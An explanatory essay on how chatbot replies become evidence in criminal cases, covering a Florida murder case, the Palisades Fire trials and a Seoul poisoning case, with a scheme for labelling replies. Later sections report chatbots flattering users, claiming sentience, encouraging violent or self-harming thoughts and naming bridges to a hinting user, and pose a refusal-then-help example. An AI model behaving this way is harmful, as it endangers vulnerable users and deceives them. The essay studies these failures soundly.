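# Whether an AI model's own replies should be preserved as evidence when its users are prosecuted

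## How a chatbot conversation becomes part of a criminal case

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI generate text in response to what a person types. People use them for homework and recipes, but also to discuss legal worries, health problems and matters they would tell nobody else. In recent years, police and prosecutors in the United States have begun to use these conversations as evidence of what a suspect knew, wanted or planned. News accounts mostly quote the suspect, but the chatbot's replies may have included warnings, refusals, practical help or encouragement. Courts can weigh those replies only if someone has kept them, which raises the question of whether anyone should be required to.

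### An exchange in a Florida murder case

Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, doctoral students at the University of South Florida, disappeared on April 16, 2026. Prosecutors in Tampa charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with murdering them and asked a judge to hold him in jail until trial. Their motion included an exchange with ChatGPT from April 13, according to an ABC News report, KJLH's *Man accused of killing USF doctoral students allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of body*. Abugharbieh allegedly asked what happens to a person "put in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster". ChatGPT answered, in the prosecutors' paraphrase, "that it sounds dangerous". He then allegedly wrote, "How would they find out."

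On its own, that last question is barely intelligible, because it doesn't identify "they" or what there is to find out. After a warning, it looks like persistence, as if the user learned that the idea was dangerous and moved straight on to the risk of detection. That reading is useful to prosecutors who have to prove premeditation. If the reply had also mentioned that sanitation workers sometimes discover bodies, the same five words would be a follow-up to a point the software had raised, and a defense lawyer could present them as idle curiosity. If the reply had dealt only with the danger to a living person shut in a bag, the user would have received a warning, but not one about crime.

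Published accounts do not settle which of these is closest, because they paraphrase the reply and disagree about which question it answered. WUSF's *Affidavit reveals suspect's timeline, grisly details surrounding slayings of USF students* (2026) says only that the chatbot "provides an answer" to the dumpster question. *What to know about how the suspect in the killing of 2...* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WUSF, links the "dangerous" remark to different questions, about changing a car's identification number and keeping a gun at home without a license. KJLH dates those questions to April 15. If the AP version is right, the warning came two days later, and "How would they find out" followed a reply whose content nobody has published. The ABC report's sequence is more likely, because the report follows the motion's wording more closely and Levenson's CNN article, *How ChatGPT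 conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*, gives the same order.

Abugharbieh told detectives that he had nothing to do with the disappearances. A grand jury indicted him on May 7, 2026, and prosecutors filed notice that they would seek the death penalty, as the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office announced in *State Attorney's Office Seeking Death Penalty for Man Accused of Murdering Two USF Students* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in writing on May 18, and the court set a jury trial for November 3, 2027, according to WUSF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026). Tampa Bay 28, a local television station, reported that a status hearing was set for December 10. The prosecutors' allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

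ChatGPT's replies also matter to a second inquiry. On April 29, the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office announced that state prosecutors would join the case to examine Abugharbieh's interactions with ChatGPT (*State Attorney Suzy Lopez and Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier Announce Public Safety Partnership*, 2026). Their task includes assessing whether those interactions contributed to the crimes and whether OpenAI bears any legal responsibility, which would be hard to judge from the suspect's questions alone.

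### What a reply is and where it comes from

A user message, or prompt, is whatever a person types, says or uploads to a chatbot. The reply is the text, image or other output that the AI model returns. A transcript sets out a conversation's messages and replies in order. The log is the record kept by the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, and it may include data that never appeared on the user's screen, such as exact times, the model version and flags raised by safety software. A filing that lists only a suspect's questions therefore omits the replies, and even a full transcript may omit much of what is in the log.

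The model does not look up a stored answer. For each reply, software first assembles one block of text, known as the context. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or app maker, which the user usually cannot see), the conversation so far and, in some products, notes saved from the user's earlier conversations. From this context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In the standard method, a token with score *z*ᵢ has the probability

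*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the provider or app maker chooses. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent; at 0.5 the front-runner rises to about 87 percent. Whenever a less likely token comes up, it becomes part of the context for everything after it, so two replies to an identical message can part ways within a sentence.

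For this reason, asking the question again is a poor way to recover a lost reply. Shortly after the filing became public, a reporter asked ChatGPT the dumpster question for Gizmodo's *Florida Murder Suspect Reportedly Asked ChatGPT What Happens If You Put Someone...*. ChatGPT answered as if the person in the bag were alive and explained that suffocation could come quickly. It also urged the reporter to contact the authorities if he had witnessed this, and offered further help.

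A prosecutor could fairly summarize that answer as "sounds dangerous", although its warning concerned a lack of air. Its mention of the authorities would also explain who "they" were in the follow-up, which would make the follow-up look worse for the user. But the test cannot show that Abugharbieh received a similar answer. The reporter used the free version without logging in, about two weeks after the original exchange, and without any earlier conversation that may have shaped the original reply. Gizmodo acknowledged that it was unclear how much information the suspect had shared with the chatbot. Even with the same model, system prompt and preceding messages, random sampling could have produced a different reply.

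### How a conversation differs from a search history

Legal experts who spoke to CNN likened chatbot evidence to internet searches, which prosecutors have shown to American juries for years. Levenson gave the example of Brian Walshe, who was found guilty in 2025 of murdering his wife, Ana. Prosecutors showed the jury his Google searches, including "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" and a question about whether someone can be charged with murder without a body.

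Each of those queries makes sense by itself. The search engine returned links to pages that other people had written, and a juror could see why the query mattered to the prosecution without knowing which links came up. But to understand "How would they find out", a juror would need to see the chatbot reply that came before it. A chatbot also writes its answer for the particular user and often ends by inviting more. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) observes that these systems often encourage users to spell out their thoughts, and may affirm or build on a user's obsessions. When this happens, the user's later messages are partly a product of the chatbot's earlier replies, and a record of the user's words alone would make the ideas look entirely the user's own.

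The contrast has limits, because a page of search results can prompt the next search, and people can dispute what a bare query meant. At the murder trials of Karen Read, who was charged over a Boston police officer's death in the snow, lawyers argued about what a witness had meant by searching "(how) long to die in cold". Read was acquitted of the most serious charges. Search engines now also place AI-written summaries above their links, so some recent search histories raise the same difficulty. The comparison the experts drew for CNN holds up reasonably well for the user's own words, but less well for the chatbot's replies, which have no close counterpart in a list of links.

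Some public accounts of these cases still leave out the chatbot or its replies. When the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office announced that it would seek the death penalty, it credited "cell phone data and search history" with leading investigators to Abugharbieh and did not mention a chatbot. Malkin describes the case of Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old whom a Virginia court sentenced in September 2025 to 25 years for first-degree murder. The article quotes Robertson's question to My AI about shooting people who came onto his property, but not My AI's reply. That omission is natural in a short article, but a case file that left out the reply would be incomplete.

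### Routes into the case file

Police often find the conversation on the suspect's own phone or computer and need nothing from the provider. Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri State University student, let officers search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot, according to the technology site TechSpot. They found messages he had sent to ChatGPT soon afterward, including "Is there any way they could know it was me." Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years of probation in July 2026. People can usually refuse such a search unless police have a warrant, but Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most consent. An open chat app will generally show both sides of the conversation, but not conversations the user has deleted or the parts of the log that the provider doesn't show users.

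Investigators can obtain that fuller record by serving a warrant on the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government and law-enforcement requests in the second half of 2025, more than four times the total for the same months of 2024. Most such requests start with a known suspect, but a 2025 federal warrant required OpenAI to search for prompts to identify an unknown user. It was the first known order of its kind, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence*.

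Sometimes a case begins when the provider reports a user to law enforcement. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behavior. Its staff can review them, and the company may alert police if the reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others.

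Users can also supply the conversation themselves. ChatGPT and several of its rivals let account holders download their history as a file. A defendant can use this file to present replies that the prosecution left out, provided that the conversation still exists and someone can get into the account while the defendant is in jail. Finally, a suspect may paste a prompt and its reply into a chat with an undercover agent. The agent then has only what the suspect chose to copy, and the suspect may have trimmed or altered it first.

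The news reports do not make clear how investigators obtained the Abugharbieh exchange. Three days after prosecutors filed their motion, an OpenAI spokesman said the company was looking into the reports and would support law enforcement, according to WUSF. His statement suggests that OpenAI learned of the matter from the press and had not already answered a warrant, which is weak evidence that investigators got the exchange from a device rather than from OpenAI.

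The variety of routes helps explain why nobody has a good count of these cases. In 2026 The Washington Post counted 12 public court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. According to TechSpot's report on that count, the true number is probably higher because much of the evidence that investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. A guilty plea can end a case before anyone presents the chats in open court, and a phone search by consent does not appear in a provider's figures. The 80-odd accounts in OpenAI's half-year total far exceed 12, although some of those requests will have led to no charges. The Post's figure also includes civil suits, such as one in which lawyers for social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who was suing their clients.

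### Kept, obtained, considered, proved

Using a chatbot's reply as evidence raises four separate questions: whether anyone kept it, whether a party can obtain it, whether the court may consider it, and what it proves. Discussions of chatbot evidence tend to conflate these questions, but different people decide each one, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

Whether a reply still exists depends mainly on the provider's retention practices, what the user has deleted and whether anyone ordered the data preserved in time. Obtaining it requires legal power over whoever holds it. When the Texas attorney Virginia Hammerle told CNN that her firm treats anything typed into ChatGPT as potentially "discoverable", she meant that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand it, not that a jury will see it. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to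 preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted and to hand over 20 million conversations, as Malkin recounts. Neither order made those conversations admissible at trial, because preservation, disclosure and admission are separate steps.

A judge decides whether to admit a conversation as evidence, considering matters such as relevance, authentication (showing that the text is what its presenter says it is) and hearsay (the rule against using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true). Disputes over confidentiality can arise earlier, when a defendant argues that prosecutors may not read the conversation. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, made this argument about his conversations with Claude on possible defenses to fraud charges. A federal judge in New York ruled that the chats had no protection, since Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's attorneys had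 not told him to consult it. The ruling did not settle how much any given reply could prove. Heppner was convicted at trial in May 2026.

Prosecutors in the Abugharbieh case evidently obtained some record of the reply, since they were able to paraphrase it. A judge ordered him held without bond on April 28, after the motion had described the exchange, but a detention ruling does not determine what a trial jury may see. The weight of the reply will depend on its exact words and on whether Abugharbieh read them before he typed his next question.

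## What a reply can show about the user

A chatbot's reply can be evidence about the person who received it even if the reply is wrong. If ChatGPT tells a user that a drug can kill, a prosecutor can use the reply to show that the user had been warned, whether or not ChatGPT is an authority on medicine. Replies can help show whether a user knew of a danger, whether they carried on after a refusal, what they meant by a short message, and whether an idea was theirs or the model's.

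Forensic statisticians express the strength of an inference like these as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(exchange | prosecution's account) / P(exchange | innocent account)

If the ratio is 1, the exchange is equally likely on both accounts and proves nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five people who plan to drug somebody would ask a chatbot whether sleeping pills can kill, and that one in fifty people with an ordinary prescription would ask the same. The ratio is then 10. Nobody has measured the real rates, so no court could calculate the real ratio, but the formula shows that an innocent explanation weakens the evidence by raising the bottom number, the probability that an innocent person would have the same exchange. A reply, together with the user's reaction to it, can change either probability substantially.

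### Four inferences and what defeats them

To prove *knowledge* from a reply, a prosecutor has to establish that the reply described the danger, that it arrived before the act, and that the user read and believed it. A log can supply the wording and the time, but it can't show that anyone read to the end of a long answer. The best evidence of reading is often the user's next message, if it picks up a detail that appeared only in the reply. Belief is harder to prove, since chatbots make factual mistakes and providers warn users about them. Curiosity or research for a novel can explain why a user asked without planning to do harm, but it doesn't show that they were unaware of the danger. A novelist who learns from ChatGPT that a drug is lethal still knows that it is lethal. Replies can also help the accused. If ChatGPT wrongly described a dose as safe, that would be evidence that the user did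 not know the risk.

When a user repeats a request after a refusal, prosecutors can argue persistence. This argument assumes that the user saw the refusal and still wanted the same thing for the same purpose, and that the reason for the refusal was related to the crime. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb puts the user on notice in a way that a refusal over copyright or taste does not. Chatbots also refuse harmless requests, so people have ordinary reasons to reword them. For example, a screenwriter whose murder scene trips a safety filter will probably try again.

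The meaning of a message such as "yes" or "do it anyway" depends on what it answers. The same is true of "How would they find out", which Abugharbieh allegedly typed. A party who uses the AI's reply to interpret such a message needs the reply's exact words. The party also needs to know that this reply was the one on the screen, because a user can edit a message or ask for a new answer and leave several versions behind. If the user had changed the subject, the reply can't be used to interpret the message.

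The order of messages and replies can help show whether an idea came from the user or the model. If the distinctive detail of a plan first appears in a reply and the user then adopts it, the model probably supplied it. Establishing this requires the whole conversation and any saved notes from earlier ones. Even then, the user may have already had the idea without typing it, or may have steered the model with leading questions. The user may also have adopted the detail for a story, without planning anything. Acting on a suggestion does not make an act unintentional, so the origin of an idea usually bears more on premeditation and blame than on whether the person meant to act.

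### The Palisades Fire prosecution

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting a brush fire just after midnight on January 1, 2025. Firefighters put it out, but investigators concluded that it smoldered among roots until strong winds revived it on January 7 as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he lit the first fire, according to *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026), an Associated Press story in Claims Journal. They had phone data that placed him in a hilltop clearing near the point of origin, a lighter from his car with his DNA on it, and statements to investigators that conflicted with the location of his 911 calls. The defense blamed New Year's fireworks. Prosecutors cited his use of ChatGPT mainly as evidence of motive.

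Michael Montevidoni, the lead agent from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, reviewed more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Montevidoni's testimony that Rinderknecht had used it as a "diary" for his grievances about wealth and climate change. Jurors heard that he had asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" and had written that loneliness and the cost of living made him anxious. The report doesn't give ChatGPT's answers, which could matter a good deal. His later complaints about the rich would read very differently after a reply that blamed the rich than after one that suggested seeing a therapist.

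Chat logs, like diaries, can contain fantasy, but outside evidence sometimes rules that out. On November 1, 2024, Rinderknecht told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible and felt "so liberated". The ATF affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) also cites a message from two months earlier in which he told a relative the same thing. He evidently did not invent the incident for the chatbot, although burning a book is very different from setting fire to a hillside.

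Judge Anne Hwang instructed jurors that the ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence of the central arson claims, and that they could consider them only for motive, state of mind or intent. The distinction is sensible, but hard to keep in mind during days of testimony about the defendant's anger. Kevin Kelm, the prosecution's expert on arsonists' behavior, described Rinderknecht's conduct as consistent with an arsonist motivated by "societal revenge". He also referred to the "dystopian image" Rinderknecht had made with ChatGPT, according to Fox News' *Palisades Fire suspect allegedly driven by 'societal revenge,' behavioral analyst testifies*. Ed Nordskog, a former fire investigator who testified for the defense, said investigators were choosing to read the information "in a very sinister way".

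The choice of extracts from the 8,000 interactions also matters. Montevidoni described dozens of images on related themes, which would be a small fraction of the total. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, pointed out that investigators had never found searches about arson or the best way to start a fire. Showing that a subject like this never came up requires the whole record rather than extracts. It also requires the replies, because a chatbot can raise a subject that the user never mentioned.

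### The pictures of a burning city

Before the trial, the defense tried to suppress everything investigators had obtained with search warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city on Rinderknecht's phone. A federal judge refused in April 2026, finding that the government had relied on more than Rinderknecht's presence near the scene to get the warrants (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). That ruling concerned how investigators got the images, not whether jurors would see them. At a later hearing, Hwang barred prosecutors from introducing them (Associated Press, *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused*, San Mateo Daily Journal). Haney had called the images "very, very prejudicial". Prosecutors could still show the jury what Rinderknecht had typed to generate them.

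The images were also replies, so Hwang admitted the user's prompts in these exchanges but excluded some of the software's replies. There is a good case for this division, because a user who asks for a burning forest chooses the forest and the fire, while the model fills in the faces, the height of the flames and the look of the city. Jurors could easily hold those details against the user.

Jurors saw ChatGPT's written replies, according to the Bloomberg report *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* (News Times, 2026). Rinderknecht had asked it to depict a tsunami, burning trees and a fleeing crowd, some of them "screaming and suffering and drowning". ChatGPT replied that the request "still" included elements that broke its content policy, "such as the depiction of widespread suffering". He answered, "That's the reality." The transcript also showed that he cursed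 at the chatbot after it refused and ordered it to "Stick to what you said initially".

ChatGPT's quoted reply is narrower than the summary in Bloomberg's opening, which says ChatGPT told Rinderknecht that the scenery was too violent. The reply cites a company's rules about pictures and does not warn that fire is dangerous or that arson is a crime. Rinderknecht's persistence therefore shows that he badly wanted the picture and lost his temper when he couldn't have it. Prosecutors could fairly use that as evidence of anger, but it is weak evidence that he would light a fire, because many people who would never do so want violent pictures or swear at software.

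The reply matters more to the meaning of "That's the reality." Without it, the remark directly follows a request for burning trees and drowning people, and could be read as a grim prediction. As an answer to the model's objection about suffering, the remark reads as a defense of the picture, because an image of the world should show how much suffering the world contains. A political cartoonist might argue something similar. This reading fits the defense's view of Rinderknecht as a man with strong opinions, but prosecutors could still say that those opinions were his motive.

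A record of his messages alone would have left all of this out. The replies show that he reworded at least some of his requests because ChatGPT had refused earlier versions. Without the replies, several requests in a row for similar scenes look like a fixation. Prosecutors would also have lost evidence, since they could not show that he kept asking after being refused.

The origin of the imagery is less clear than the trial coverage suggests. In his opening statement, prosecutor Matt O'Brien showed jurors a prompt that began, "So on the far left, we're going to have a burning forest", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). The affidavit attributes to Rinderknecht a far more polished prompt, dated July 11, 2024, which asks for "a dystopian painting divided into distinct parts that blend together seamlessly". It also places a burning forest on the far left. Beyond the forest, a crowd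 of poor people press against a gate with a dollar sign while the rich laugh and dance on the other side.

O'Brien's version sounds like dictated speech. The one in the affidavit resembles text that ChatGPT produced at the time, when it normally expanded a user's request into a longer prompt for its image generator, DALL-E 3. But Rinderknecht may equally have written both, or asked ChatGPT to tidy his draft and then sent back the result. "Stick to what you said initially" at least suggests that ChatGPT had already described a composition of its own. The burning forest and the fleeing crowd appear in his rough version, so those ideas were probably his. It would take the complete exchange to establish whether he or ChatGPT added the gate and the dancing, which mattered because prosecutors argued that he hated the rich.

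### The cigarette question

At about 12:17 a.m. on January 1, on his way down the hill, Rinderknecht finally got through to 911. During the call he typed a question to ChatGPT: "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes", apparently meaning "lit". According to the affidavit, ChatGPT answered "Yes" and gave an explanation, which the affidavit does not reproduce. The Associated Press places the question later, while he was filming firefighters, but the affidavit's timing is more reliable because a three-minute screen recording on his phone captured both his attempts to reach 911 and the question.

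The ATF agent who swore the affidavit concluded that Rinderknecht wanted to preserve evidence of himself helping and to create evidence of an innocent cause. *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*, a CNN report by Hannah, Watt and Andone, reports that the defense said he had behaved like a concerned citizen. He might also have been genuinely afraid that he had started the fire by accident. Investigators excluded a cigarette as the cause because of the weather and how fast the fire grew, but he couldn't have known their findings that night, so he could still have been afraid. His later conflicting statements about whether he had smoked on the hillside count against him.

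The "Yes" appears to be evidence of knowledge, because within minutes of the fire's start Rinderknecht had an answer that an accidental fire could be his fault. But this is hard to reconcile with the prosecution's own theory. If he asked the question only to leave a trace of innocence, he did not need the answer and may never have read it. The screen recording, unlike a provider's log, could show whether the reply appeared and how long he kept it open. The affidavit's description of the recording mentions only the question.

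The missing explanation could matter more than the "Yes", because it could change how Rinderknecht's later conduct looks even though his question stays the same. If the reply said that carelessness brings lighter penalties than arson, a guilty man would have had a reason to adopt the cigarette story, and his wavering about smoking three weeks later would look like a result of the reply. Rinderknecht also drove off at about 12:20 a.m., passed the fire engines, turned around and followed them back. The affidavit treats his return as typical of arsonists, but if the reply advised anyone who causes a fire to report it and stay nearby, he would have had an innocent reason to return.

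### Questions with no published answer

About a week after agents interviewed him and seized his devices in late January 2025, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to make sure an iCloud account no longer held any media or messages. Montevidoni told jurors that Rinderknecht seemed to be trying to delete everything. A local television report, ABC 7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*, says that shortly after agents served a search warrant, he asked how to delete all video messages. The timing makes concealment a natural reading, but someone whose phone has been seized may want to keep private material out of reach for reasons unconnected with a fire. Luciano-Adams notes that investigators never gained access to the account's full contents.

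Neither report quotes ChatGPT's answer. A list of steps would show that he had the means to delete the files. A warning about destroying evidence would be more damaging if he went ahead, because he could no longer say that he hadn't realized deleting them might be wrong.

The same gap affects Montevidoni's most alarming testimony, about messages from the summer of 2025. He said that Rinderknecht had asked for the home address of DoorDash's chief executive, said he was going to kill him, and asked whether the man had security cameras and whether his children were home. If ChatGPT refused the first request, the later questions show that Rinderknecht persisted after a refusal that concerned violence, which the refusal about the pictures did not. If it gave an address, he was following up on help he had received. The messages are serious either way, but they came months after the fire.

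### The mistrial and the conviction

The jury could not agree on any of the three charges, and Hwang declared a mistrial on June 26, 2026. Futterman (2026) reported for NPR that ten jurors had voted not guilty and two guilty. One of the ten, who identified herself as Syrena, told reporters there was "just not enough proof". She said Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT was "just being human" and that she often talked to it herself. In an interview with CBS's Los Angeles station, relayed by TechSpot, she said she did not believe the logs proved anything.

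Her view amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1. Lonely, innocent people confide in chatbots too, so his confidences are little evidence of guilt. This argument is strong for the question "Why am I so angry all the time?" but weaker for the cigarette question, because few people would type that during a 911 call. She also had reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. She doubted that Rinderknecht had been alone in the area, and thought that he shouldn't bear responsibility for the whole disaster when firefighters should have known that the earlier fire might return.

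A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht of arson and destruction of property by means of fire on November 20, 2026 (Phillips and Johnson, 2026, *Verdict reached in retrial over deadly California wildfire arson case*). Prosecutors had argued that he was "mad at everything" in the days before the fire (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*). *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors cited his testimony as key evidence, but it remains unclear how they viewed the ChatGPT logs.

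The two trials don't show that jurors first rejected the chatbot evidence and then accepted it, because too much else differed. The jurors were different people, and the second jury heard and relied on the defendant's testimony. CNN's account of the first defense case mentions residents, a security guard and fire experts, but not Rinderknecht. Prosecutors may also have changed their presentation. After the mistrial, a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades Fire prosecution* advised them to rethink it, along with their choice of jurors.

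Trial outcomes can't show how much weight the logs carried. Suppose jurors convict only when they put the odds of guilt at 19 to 1 or higher, which is a probability of at least 95 percent. If the other evidence produces odds of 4 to 1 at the first trial and 10 to 1 at the second, and the logs triple the odds each time, the totals are 12 to 1 and 30 to 1, so only the second jury convicts. The outcomes would be the same if the logs had no effect and the other evidence alone produced odds of 12 to 1 and 30 to 1. Real jurors don't calculate like this, but the problem is the same because each vote reflects all the evidence together, and the court doesn't ask jurors how much each piece counted.

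### Sleeping pills and knowledge in Seoul

A South Korean court explained what it inferred from a defendant's conversations with ChatGPT. On August 27, 2026, Seoul Northern District Court sentenced Kim So-young, 20, to life imprisonment for murdering two men and injuring three others with drinks that contained benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It acquitted her of injuring a fourth man, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). Kim admitted giving men the drugs but said she had only wanted to put them to sleep to stop them from touching her. The main dispute over the murder charges was therefore whether she knew the men might die.

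Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026) reports that the judgment quoted Kim's chats with ChatGPT. In December 2025, after one man had lost consciousness and gone to hospital, she asked whether antidepressants and sleeping pills would show up in a drug test. In January, before she met another man, she asked, "Can a person die from taking too many sleeping pills?" ChatGPT answered that this could happen "in the worst case". She also asked what sentences people receive for involuntary manslaughter and for causing death by abandonment. That day she left the man unconscious in a motel, and he died.

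The court accepted that Kim might not have known of the mortal danger at first, but found that she learned of it from ChatGPT and other sources. It convicted her on conditional intent, which broadly means foreseeing a possible death and going ahead regardless. In the judges' words, as translated in Financial News' *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case* (2026), she "gradually became aware of the risk of death from drug use" through her questions about overdoses and about mixing sleeping pills with alcohol. The Korean press calls this her "AI search history", but only ChatGPT's answer could give her the knowledge, since asking whether pills can kill is, on its own, just as consistent with not knowing.

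The reply meets the conditions for knowledge unusually well because it described the danger, came before the fatal meeting, and answered a direct question in plain terms. Kim's question about manslaughter sentences suggests that she had understood it, since someone who believed the pills were harmless would have little reason to ask about punishment for a death. She had told ChatGPT that she had been prescribed sleeping pills herself, which would be an innocent reason to ask about overdoses but would hardly explain the question about causing death by abandonment.

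Kim might have learned of the danger without ChatGPT, because she had already seen a man lose consciousness after one of her drinks, though he survived. The published reply concerns an overdose of pills, while the court's finding also covers mixing them with alcohol. A lawyer for the victims said that Kim had asked ChatGPT about mixing them too, but the press reports do not quote the answer.

The wording fits the level of intent the court found. A user who reads that death could follow "in the worst case" learns that death is possible, which is what conditional intent requires. The answer would be weak evidence that Kim set out to kill, and the judges cited the absence of direct intent in her favor at sentencing. Financial News' *'Death Penalty Sought,' Kim So-young Receives Life Sentence* (2026) reports that both Kim and the prosecutors, who had sought the death penalty, appealed. Her conviction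 and sentence could therefore still change.

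## What a reply can show about the model and its maker

The Seoul judges used ChatGPT's answer about sleeping pills as evidence of what Kim So-young knew. The answer is also evidence about ChatGPT, because it shows what the software told someone who was about to drug a man. A prosecutor could call the answer a warning, while a lawyer for a victim's family could say it confirmed what the pills would do. Anyone who uses replies as evidence about a model or the company that runs it therefore needs labels that don't depend on which side is speaking.

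### Labels that two readers would apply alike

Six labels cover most of what matters in a criminal case. The table's examples come from an invented conversation in which a man says he wants to win back a former partner who has blocked his number.

| Label | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply states that the model will not do some or all of what the user asked | "I can't help you find her address." |
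| Warning | The reply names a danger, a harm or a legal consequence of what the user is discussing | "Turning up at her home would frighten her and may be a crime." |
| Neutral information | The reply states facts without serving a harmful purpose that the user has declared | "A protection order is a court order that limits contact." |
| Practical help | The reply supplies something the user could use toward a harmful purpose they have declared | "You could message her from a new number." |
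| Encouragement | The reply approves of the user's plan or belief, or urges the user to go ahead | "You deserve an answer. Don't give up on her." |
| Escalation | The reply introduces a more serious act, target or belief than the user had expressed | "Messages are easy to ignore. Go to her house." |

Technology companies also use "escalation" for passing a conversation to human staff, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here.

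Readers should label passages instead of whole replies, because one reply can contain both a warning and help. They should judge each passage by the conversation up to that point and ignore what the user did later. An answer about train times is not encouragement just because the user later robbed someone. Readers also need to note what the model refused or encouraged. For example, ChatGPT's refusal to draw suffering crowds for Jonathan Rinderknecht was not a refusal to help with arson.

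A refusal followed by help gets both labels, in order. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to break into a car, the user says it is for a novel, and the chatbot then describes the method through a character. The refusal gave the user notice that the request was a problem, but he still got the method. A summary that mentions only the refusal makes the provider look careful and the user look stubborn, while one that leaves out the refusal has the opposite effect.

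Agreement with a delusion is harder to label. If a user writes that his neighbor is poisoning his water, "That sounds frightening" acknowledges a feeling and gets none of the six labels. "You're right to suspect him" is encouragement, but of a belief rather than an act. "He may be planning something worse" is escalation, because the user had not suggested it. Readers who record only "encouragement" would not distinguish agreeing that the neighbor is dangerous from agreeing that the user should attack him.

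Public facts can also become practical help. The hours when a library is busiest are neutral information for nearly everyone, but not for a user who has written that he wants to shoot people there. Anyone could have looked the hours up, which affects how much difference the answer made but not what kind of answer it was. For evidence about the model, it also matters whether the user's declaration was in the context from which the software produced the reply. If he had declared his plan in a separate conversation that the software did not carry over, the model could not have connected the plan with the question.

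Hints cause the most disagreement. In a 2025 test of chatbots as therapists, the Stanford researcher Jared Moore and others sent a message that mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots named bridges. A human reader sees the danger at once, although the user did not state it. For consistency, it is better to label that reply neutral information and note the hint separately than to let each reader guess what the user meant, though the label will sometimes be too lenient on the model.

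### What studies of real and simulated conversations found

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) applied a much larger set of labels to real conversations. The study analyzed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The researchers wrote 28 codes, each with examples of messages that did and did not fit. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so a Gemini model did most of the labelling. Using the three preceding messages as context, it scored from 0 to 10 how well each message fit a code. Most codes applied at a score of seven or higher, but those about harm required at least a nine.

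More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages in these logs contained markers of sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement to please the user. In 21.2 percent, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged the feeling, and in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

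Moore and colleagues checked the Gemini model's labels against 560 of their own and reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement two readers would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The model and the researchers scored 0.566. The researchers scored 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so the model was not much less consistent than they were.

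To see what such a figure means for a single message, suppose two readers each give a certain label to one message in ten. By chance they would agree 82 percent of the time, mostly because both would leave the label off. A kappa of 0.566 then means they agree on about 92 percent of messages, but when one reader applies the label, the other does so only about 61 percent of the time. That much disagreement is tolerable when estimating how common something is, but a court deciding whether a particular reply encouraged a particular defendant needs to read the reply itself.

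The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the rates don't measure how chatbots treat users in general. Three preceding messages could not show a plan that the user had declared an hour earlier, and such a plan is what separates neutral information from practical help.

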